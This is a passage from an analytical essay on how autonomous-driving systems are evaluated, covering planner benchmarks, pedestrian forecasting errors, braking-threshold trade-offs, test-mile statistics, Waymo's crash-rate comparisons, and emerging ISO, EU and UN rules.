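PDM-Closed's score of 92 calls for some caution, because its designers modelled its internal scoring on nuPlan's. The human drivers' recorded paths scored only 80 when replayed in the same simulation, partly because the simulated car did not follow them exactly. But learned planners clearly had trouble at the time. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's account of its 2023 competition, reports that they needed further processing to drive in closed loop.

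PDM-Closed scored 42 across all of interPlan. On jaywalkers, it did worse than the simpler rule it was built on. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that it evaluates possible speeds only two seconds ahead, and that in two of the ten scenarios a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds. In another scenario, the car swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting. Its forecasting method probably contributed too, because someone standing at a bus stop has a speed of zero and is forecast to stay there.

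Ten scenarios are too few to rank planners with close scores, because one collision can lower a score by up to ten points. PDM-Open scored 56 on jaywalkers without any data on them, presumably because a car that never reacts sometimes passes before or after the pedestrian is in its way. The two scores of zero are stronger evidence of failure.

Hallgarten and colleagues also had a language model choose among behaviours such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and used PDM-Closed to work out the details. With the best of three language models, the overall score rose from 42 to 53. The jaywalker score was 48 with all three, the same as with PDM-Closed alone. These models are now old, but the design would also limit a newer one, because the language model decided only once a second and PDM-Closed still set the speed.

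### Newer drivers that work from sensor data

Learned drivers have since overtaken PDM-Closed in ordinary traffic on NAVSIM, a benchmark also based on recorded driving. The driver plans once from recorded sensor data, and the program follows the plan for four seconds while the other road users replay their recorded movements. NAVSIM then checks the plan for danger instead of comparing it with the human's path. Its original score is

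collision × road × (5 × time margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12,

where a collision that is the car's fault, or leaving the road, normally brings the whole score to zero. PDM-Closed, with the true positions of other road users, scores 89.1 out of 100, according to *iPad* (2025). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list a learned driver called DriveSuprim at 93.5.

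Wang and colleagues also checked whether such scores predict results on Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models. Distance from the recorded drive did not predict them. Among seven drivers, UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest closed-loop score. NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight drivers, where 1 would mean an identical order.

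The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM but came only fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful. By their own description, the main score does not count slow driving, and two systems that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM beat it on Bench2Drive.

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, each with one dangerous situation. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues re-ran eight driving systems on all of them in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). The best system working from sensor data, TFv6, completed 86% of routes without an infraction. A rule-based system with access to the simulator's true positions completed 91%.

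High scores on Bench2Drive don't show that a driver can handle unfamiliar situations. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that the drivers are tested in towns they saw in training. A car can even get a mediocre score without using its sensors. On a ten-route subset, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested one that just followed the route at 5 metres per second. It scored 48.6, while the well-known drivers UniAD and VAD scored 53.4 and 52.4. Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's own steering controller, which often overrode the model. When the researchers prevented the controller from doing this, UniAD's score fell to 19.8 and it completed no routes without an infraction. VAD's score hardly changed.

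### Familiar routes and altered ones

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much familiarity matters to learned drivers, using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same place and traffic, but one contains a standard situation and the other changes one thing about it. The table shows the share of routes that each of five of the seven drivers completed without an infraction, averaged over three runs.

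| Driver | Works from | Familiar | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo, with a language model | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Orion, with a language model | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |

PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative drop although it received the true positions, so its failures cannot come from perception. For the four best drivers, a combined score fell by only 7% on average when the obstacle they had to slow down for looked different, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. It fell by 54% when they needed behaviour that was rare in their training, such as staying behind people walking along the lane. In that situation SimLingo hit someone in 87% of runs. Each of the 17 kinds of change has only about six routes, so percentages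 for a single kind are rough.

People walking in the road are a known case, since many roads have no pavement, but here they were unfamiliar because of the training data. A rule-based driver given true positions completed 95% of the altered routes. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so this result doesn't show that rule-based drivers handle unexpected situations better.

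In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested responses to rare events using 4,021 real twenty-second recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. Their search criteria included flooded roads, construction closures and pedestrians hidden by bad weather or other objects, so many of these rare situations are also known cases. A fleet driving two million miles a week would still encounter them regularly, since 0.03% of that distance is 600 miles.

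People rated three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10. A driver's plan gets the rating of a path it stays close to, or 4 if it is far from all three. The best result from 2025 that Xu and colleagues discuss is 7.99, and *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.08. The test still scores plans against a recording, and its definition of "close" is generous. At ordinary city speeds, a plan can end 4 metres beyond the rated path after three seconds and keep the full rating, even though those 4 metres could mean hitting a pedestrian instead of stopping short of her.

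These results do not settle whether language models help. The 2025 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* finds clear benefits and cites SimLingo's Bench2Drive score of 85.9, but TFv6 has since scored 94.5 without a language model. On Waymo's recordings, DriveMA, which uses a language model, leads the best driver without one by less than 0.04 points.

### From a correct position to a wrong forecast

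Prediction software often uses the map as well as a pedestrian's movement, because people mostly keep to pavements and crosswalks. Suppose that of 1,000 people walking beside a road between junctions, 20 are about to cross. A model that predicts no crossings there is right about 980 people and wrong about the 20 the car might hit. Its average error is low, so training on similar recordings does little to correct it. PDM-Open's score on recorded drives shows how well map features alone can do on this kind of measure, though it predicted the car's own path rather than a pedestrian's.

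A better model would treat the map as a starting estimate, here 2%, and revise it when the person moves. If half of those about to cross first turn towards the road, and 1% of the others do too, the chance that someone who turns is about to cross is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%.

The model can make this revision only if it is designed to allow for a crossing at that place. Uber's software in Tempe allowed for one only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

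Averaging causes a different error. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb, 2 metres from the car's lane, and people in her position are equally likely to cross or wait. Two seconds later she will be either 2.8 metres into the road or still at the kerb. A model that gives a single forecast and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 1.4 metres. She will almost certainly not be there, and that point is outside the car's lane, so the planner has no reason to brake. Forecasting only the most likely outcome is no safer if she is 60% likely to wait, because the model will predict that she stays at the kerb. The software has to keep both possibilities, and the planner has to allow for the less likely one.

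Planners can also fail by assuming that others will give way. In interPlan, an extended version of IDM changed lanes in front of faster vehicles because it wrongly expected them to brake, and some hit it. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car took the right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done so in training. A planner that expects pedestrians to wait at the kerb would usually be right, but would fail in the same way when one did not wait.

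### Copying the wrong part of human driving

Most learned drivers imitate recorded drives, which don't include the driver's reasons for acting. In recordings, the easiest way to predict whether a car will be braking half a second from now is to check whether it is braking already. A model can learn this link instead of the link between pedestrians and braking. It will then do well against recordings, where the human driver has already started to brake, but badly in closed loop, where the model has to start braking itself.

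A comparison by Dauner and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a version of PDM-Open on only the car's present motion, without the route. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised its recorded-drive score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. With the route included, the extra history made almost no difference.

Fail2Drive shows the same kind of error at construction sites. PlanT 2.0 achieved a perfect combined score of 100 on the standard version. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign standing in the lane, its score fell to 0, although it still received the positions of everything in the road. It also swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone might. The model had evidently learned to change lanes because of cones rather than because something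 blocks the road.

### Comfortable braking needs an earlier forecast

A planner that avoids hard braking for the passengers' sake has to start braking earlier. At 20 metres per second, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared must begin 3.8 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian, twice as early as the firm braking in the earlier examples. She walks 5.4 metres in that time, so she may still be on the pavement when the planner has to start braking.

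This is harmless if comfort only affects the choice among safe plans. It becomes dangerous if the planner cannot exceed the limit in an emergency, as in Tempe, or if it accepts a small risk of collision for the sake of comfort. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second to safety in an emergency.

Comfort scores can also be wrong. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still; the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight drivers. After correcting the score, they found no clear sign that better driving was less comfortable at the same speed.

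### Needless braking and missed pedestrians

Suppose cars pass a million people near the kerb, and 1,000 of those people step into a car's path. Each car's planner brakes hard when its estimate of the danger exceeds a threshold. The table compares three thresholds, using assumed rates to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Threshold | Hazards detected | False-alarm rate | Pedestrians missed | Needless brakings | Share of brakings that are needless |
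|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 53% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 300 | 100 | 12% |

The share of hard brakings that are needless is *f*(1 − *h*) / (*f*(1 − *h*) + *dh*), where *h* is the share of encounters that are real hazards, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With the low threshold, the software correctly classifies 99% of hazards and 99% of harmless people, yet nine out of ten hard brakings are needless because harmless people are much more common.

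Raising the threshold from low to medium prevents about 9,000 needless brakings but misses 90 more pedestrians. If one needless braking in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the change avoids nine collisions. Not all of the 90 pedestrians would be hit, since the car might still brake late or the person might stop, but the trade looks poor. Raising the threshold from medium to high is far worse, because it misses 200 more pedestrians and prevents only about 900 needless brakings.

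More generally, braking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, where *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, *M* is the harm of not braking for a real hazard, and *N* is the harm of braking needlessly. If *M* is 1,000 times *N*, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. When a sensible planner's forecasts are uncertain, much of its braking will therefore be needless.

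Benchmarks differ widely in how they weigh safety against delay. Waymo's raters deduct two points for an unsafe plan and one for needless braking. Taken alone, those deductions would make braking worthwhile only when *p* is above one-third. This is only a rough guide, because raters can deduct more when a plan has several faults and never score hard braking in isolation. They also judge each plan knowing what the other road users did next, so a plan that slows for someone who then waits could lose a point for reasonable caution. At least one team used the resulting score as a training reward, for a driver called Poutine. In one version of Bench2Drive's rules, two penalties for driving too slowly lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does, multiplying it by 0.49 rather than 0.5.

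Besides choosing a threshold, a planner can slow the car whenever someone might step out. Slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second shortens the stopping distance from 39 metres to 24, and it has little downside if nobody steps out. Better forecasts also help, because they reduce both misses and false alarms.

A few simulation studies measure both errors by including harmless scenes. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs each simulated pedestrian scenario with a control from the same place and moment. Some of Fail2Drive's altered routes contain only harmless objects, such as a construction site in the next lane. Most driving systems did well on these routes, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average.

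### Simulated people and rendered images

Simulated pedestrians follow either a program or a recording. In nuPlan, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so one may walk into a car that arrives earlier than the recorded car did. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 nuPlan scenarios in which the planner PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because an object suddenly appeared in front of the car or another vehicle ran a red light. Six of the other 23 involved collisions with pedestrians, all of whom were following recordings.

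In interPlan, pedestrians start to walk when the car approaches, which is fairer to the planner but leaves out much of what real pedestrians do, such as hesitating, turning back, or waiting to see whether the car is slowing. If simulated pedestrians always walk straight at a constant speed, a planner that forecasts constant speed will be right about anyone already walking, and its score will be too high. Dauner and colleagues found nuPlan's reactive vehicles unrealistically passive, so a planner that relies on others to give way can also do better in the simulator than it would on a street.

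Computer-generated scenes may make perception look better than it is because they contain fewer kinds of people, clothing and glare than real ones. The *Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* study, for instance, used only eight child figures. Results may also look worse than they should if software trained on real images handles artificial textures poorly. Newer simulators such as AlpaSim, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, use neural networks to produce photorealistic images, but an image that looks right to a person can still contain small flaws that cause detection errors.

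Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that doing well in CARLA is not enough for real roads, but regard it as a necessary first step. That is reasonable for the driving systems they tested, which had learned to drive in CARLA. A system trained on real streets could fail in CARLA simply because the images look artificial, and that failure would be weak evidence of how it responds to a real pedestrian.

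## Statistics: what test miles and crash rates can and cannot show

Track testers and simulation researchers choose the situations a car meets, but on public roads those situations depend on traffic. Companies usually report aggregate figures for public-road driving, such as miles driven or crashes per million miles. These figures can be strong evidence about driving as a whole and still provide almost none about how a car handles a particular situation.

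### Many rare surprises

One way to make an automated car safer is to drive it a long way and fix whatever goes wrong. Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary test programmes to show when this works. Each covers a billion miles, and in each the car initially meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles.

Two hypothetical test programmes each drive 1 billion miles and meet about 1,000 surprises. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Nearly all the surprises the testers see are different, so they meet only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

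According to the heavy-tail argument, many situations, each very rare, can together carry a large risk that testing barely reduces. If a kind of surprise occurs on average λ times per mile, the chance that *n* test miles miss it is e^(−λ*n*). If two test programmes each encounter about 1,000 surprises in *n* miles, spread evenly across 100 kinds in the first and 100,000 in the second, then fixing every kind seen leaves about 0.005% of the risk in the first (λ*n* = 10) and 99% in the second (λ*n* = 0.01).

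In his 2026 essay, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million tickets would probably not include a grand prize winner, although the grand prize matters most. He doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and thinks reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level is "easily a decade away".

Nobody has shown publicly how heavy the tail of road hazards is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) claims only that such a distribution "could" defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A developer could estimate it by sorting failures into kinds and counting the failures whose kind has appeared only once. Their share of all failures is roughly the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. That share would be about 99% in the programme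 with 100,000 kinds and practically zero in the one with 100. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort, since "drove past a school bus" could be one kind or several.

The heavier the tail of rare situations, the more a developer should want to get the common ones right, because testing can reach those. Suppose that half of a car's surprises come from one common situation and the other half from 50,000 rare ones, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In a billion miles, testers would meet about 500 of the rare ones. Fixing all 500 would lower total risk by 0.5%, while fixing the common one would lower it by 50%.

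### How many clean miles, how many clean encounters

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Driving that far would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence.

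The calculation is simplest when a test records no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent encounter, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent encounters can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

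The rule also applies to miles driven. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four urban areas, excluding freeways. That is one per 45 million miles, so a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles, because similar rates are hard to tell apart.

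Ordinary crashes are frequent enough that their rate can be tested much sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The 3/*n* rule gives a similar figure of 0.9 million miles without a crash, based on the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

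The natural unit for measuring failures in a known case is the encounter. To support a claim that a car fails at no more than one in 10,000 night-time midblock crossings, a tester needs 30,000 crossings without a failure. If the car fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 crossings in total, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

A good system can also fail this test by bad luck. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 crossings, a third of the claimed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a system far better than the claim to be reasonably sure of passing.

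Collecting the encounters may not take long. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets one such crossing every 200 miles (an assumed figure), it has 10,000 encounters a week and reaches the required 30,000 in three weeks. But a failure rate of one in 10,000 would also mean about one failure a week for that fleet. Not every failure hits someone, but a company might well want a rate of one in a million. Showing that would take three million clean crossings, or nearly six years of driving at the same pace.

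### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule assumes that each encounter is an independent sample of the situations the car will meet in service. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If those runs had been independent and free of pedestrian collisions, the rule would have put the risk below one collision in about 16,700 runs. But the runs repeated the same road, lamps and crosswalks, and many may have involved no jaywalker, so they provided little evidence about how the cars would handle a woman pushing a bicycle across the lanes.

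Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* encounters come in groups of *m* similar ones, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent encounters, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the 30,000 crossings come from 300 combinations of place and conditions, with 100 crossings in each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 2,750, and the supported claim shrinks from one failure in 10,000 to about one in 900. If every crossing within a group always turned out the same way, they would be worth 300. Adding new streets, clothing and walking patterns helps much more than repeating old ones.

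After a software update, some earlier encounters no longer count as evidence, because they tested an older version of the system. How many still count depends on what changed. Engineers can recheck perception on recordings of old crossings, but they cannot simply carry over the braking results if prediction or planning has changed, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed around school buses. A large fleet can accumulate enough new encounters with a common situation in weeks, but for the rare surprises in Koopman's example, a billion miles would not be enough even without updates.

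### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has now driven enough miles for its overall injury record to be statistically meaningful. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. The latest such paper on Waymo's page, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the paper found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists than the human benchmarks.

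A preprint by Teoh and colleagues provides a check from outside Waymo. It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. They took Waymo's mileage from Kusano and colleagues, so their study and the company's largely cover the same driving and are not separate samples.

| Source and outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 per million miles | 3.77 | 82% lower (79% to 85%) |
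| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 per million miles | 0.21 | 95% lower (84% to 98%) |
| Waymo, injured pedestrian | 7 crashes | 93 expected | 93% lower (84% to 96%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 1.28 per million miles | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury | 0.28 per million miles | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, pedestrian struck | 1 crash | About 4 expected | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |

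The intervals for Waymo's figures are approximations calculated from the number of crashes. When the human sample is very large, dividing and multiplying the ratio of the two rates by e^(1.96/√*k*) gives the ends of a 95% interval, where *k* is the number of crashes in the fleet. With the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, this reproduces their interval almost exactly. With their one pedestrian crash, the factor is about 7, so their pedestrian result is consistent with both a large improvement and a deterioration. Waymo's seven crashes in over five times the distance are much more informative.

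By the same formula, precision depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group, not on how 271 million miles compares with the trillions that Americans drive each year. More human miles would hardly narrow the interval. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet test fatalities separately. A 20% reduction in fatal crashes would become statistically clear only after about 77 of them, which at the human rate above means more than four billion miles.

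### How well the comparison survives criticism

The intervals account only for chance, not for the choice of benchmark, which matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, and the same adjustment would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

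Waymo's way of accounting for location seems fairer, since dense streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend on a model. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be about 64% lower than the adjusted figure of 1.9, compared with the 90% reduction Waymo reports. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore seems more reliable than the exact size of the difference.

Crash reports are also hard to compare because companies have had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). They consider this count generous, partly because police involvement was on record for only 68% of the "yes" cases. But their percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes. This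 does not prove an undercount, since police may come because a robotaxi is blocking the road. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%.

The companies also supply the descriptions. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify them and compared the results with the coded fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. Human readers may be less influenced by that wording, though they worked from the same texts.

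Many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Nearly half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' driverless sample had nobody inside. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which narrows the gap by about 42%.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. Airbags in its cars deploy even when the cars are empty. This is a good reply, and the pedestrian figures hardly depend on passengers. As a rough test, scaling Waymo's overall injury rate up by Jang's ratio of 44 to 28 would still leave it about 72% below the benchmark.

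Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the human benchmark is far too low a bar because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human average, so careful drivers would need a rate below that to do better. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

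Needless braking could make following drivers hit a robotaxi from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, although the uncertainty range just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Rear-end collisions, counted in both directions, are still the largest group in Waymo's own injury figures, with 88 crashes where 169 were expected.

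These results can't be extended to other companies, because only Waymo has published enough mileage for such a comparison. Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars entered construction zones, so the reductions don't measure safety on those roads. Waymo pools all its software releases, because splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and notes that recent miles dominate the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect, but a fault introduced by the latest release might not show up in the average.

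### 536 crashes out of 572

According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November.

The share of crashes means little without the number of miles driven, which the article does not give. As a hypothetical example, if Waymo had driven 100 million miles in that period and all the other companies together had driven 5 million, Waymo would have had 5.4 crashes per million miles and the others 7.2. If the others had driven 20 million miles, their rate would be 1.8, and Waymo's would be three times as high.

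The count also combines crashes of very different severity. California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report any crash that causes damage, however slight, and Waymo calculates that in 41% of its federally reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The count doesn't show who caused the crashes, either.

The number of crashes can rise just because a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles fell. However, dividing by miles helps only if the incidents and the miles come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents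 come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, a mismatch the paper acknowledges.

### Fewer injuries, repeated violations

After the IIHS study appeared, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than a single viral video. A few months later, California banned Waymo from its freeways. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) reports the ban alongside the company's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes, and the two can look contradictory.

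A low injury rate per mile is compatible with a high failure rate at stopped school buses because the first is measured over miles and the second over encounters. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's injury rate and a group of human drivers with the benchmark rate each drive 100 million miles, and both meet a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles. The fleet illegally passes one in 100 of these buses, and the humans pass one in 1,000. For both groups, one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. The overall injury rates are real, but the other figures are invented for this example.

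| | Fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes from all causes | 67 | 377 |
| Stopped school buses met | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Illegal passes | 200 | 20 |
| Illegal passes per 1,000 encounters | 10 | 1 |
| Illegal passes per million miles | 2 | 0.2 |
| Children injured by those passes | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The fleet is ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, but it has 82% fewer injury crashes. Its illegal passes account for 0.3% of its injuries, far less than the random variation from year to year. Even if it never stopped for a school bus, it would have about 87 injury crashes, 77% fewer than the human drivers.

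Counting illegal passes per stopped bus reveals the fault quickly. After 5 million miles, the fleet has met 1,000 stopped buses and passed ten illegally, where human drivers would have passed one. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. Over the same distance, the fleet would have about three injury crashes, almost certainly none involving a school bus.

Adkins is therefore right when the question is whether a fleet hurts fewer people than the drivers it replaces. A single incident is weak evidence on that question, and so are several violations without collisions. But a low average crash rate does not show whether the fleet obeys a particular rule.

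Which of these should decide whether a fleet may operate is partly a matter of values. Koopman and Widen treat lower average risk as one criterion among several. They say a fleet must also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, even if total risk falls. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. One objection is that grounding a fleet over violations that injure almost nobody may lead to more deaths if people then drive themselves. This objection has some force against a citywide ban, but much less against requiring a repair or keeping cars off the roads where they fail, because the fleet can still prevent injuries elsewhere.

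The public figures only partly show how well Waymo's cars handle people crossing in the dark. At one night-time midblock crossing every 200 miles, the rate assumed earlier, the cars would have met about 1.36 million of them. Even if all seven crashes with injured pedestrians had happened there, that would be one for about every 190,000 crossings. Crash records do not show how often a car wrongly forecasts a pedestrian's path but hurts nobody because the pedestrian stops or steps back. They also cannot show whether Waymo's cars do worse in the dark than by day. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, and no mileage by time of day was available.

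## What an evaluation should contain

Crash records and mileage totals don't show how a car handles a particular situation, so developers have to test that situation deliberately. Published standards describe how to organise this testing, and regulators in Europe, at the United Nations and in the United States are writing rules for it. None of these standards or rules yet sets the number of night-time crossings a car must handle correctly.

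### Three standards that leave the numbers open

ISO 21448, which defines the four areas of known and unknown scenarios, describes a cycle in which the developer lists the harmful things the car might do and looks for design weaknesses that could cause them and conditions that would expose those weaknesses. The developer then sets a limit on the remaining risk, changes the design or the operational design domain where necessary, tests the known scenarios, searches for unknown ones and keeps monitoring after release. For the car in Tempe, an engineer could have defined a test by recording together the harm (failing to brake for a person), the weakness (a forecast that needed the object's label to stay the same) and the exposing condition (someone pushing a bicycle).

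UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address or give reasons for leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that would show, once the system is in service, if part of the argument is false. For example, if a developer claims that its software can still predict an object's movement after reclassifying it, the developer could count how often the software loses a nearby object's history.

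Under ISO 34502, the developer builds test scenarios by varying what can go wrong in perception, in the behaviour of surrounding traffic and in control of the vehicle, across the reasonably foreseeable range. The car should avoid the collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent. ISO wrote the standard for limited-access highways, so a developer of city robotaxis can use the method but will have to work out city scenarios, such as a midblock crossing, separately.

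All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and all three leave the pass marks and the number of trials to the developer. This is reasonable because the right numbers depend on where and how fast the car drives. But it means one company can test a crossing thirty times and another can test the same crossing thirty thousand times, with both following the same standard.

### European and UN rules

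In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines a list of traffic scenarios with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these systems are so complex that tests alone are not enough, and the manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

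*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. Until then, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. The amendment lifts the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, but keeps it for robotaxis.

The valet-parking annex shows how a regulator can use a scenario list. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. One test places an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, so passing on a flat, straight lane is not enough.

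The weak point is the test object, which the manufacturer specifies and the annex defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". Read literally, this definition would let a system that fails to detect toddlers pass with a bigger dummy. But a separate clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so an alert authority could still insist on a toddler-sized dummy.

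The UN rules have a wider reach. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations of their kind. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot do so must tell the forum why. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

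Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

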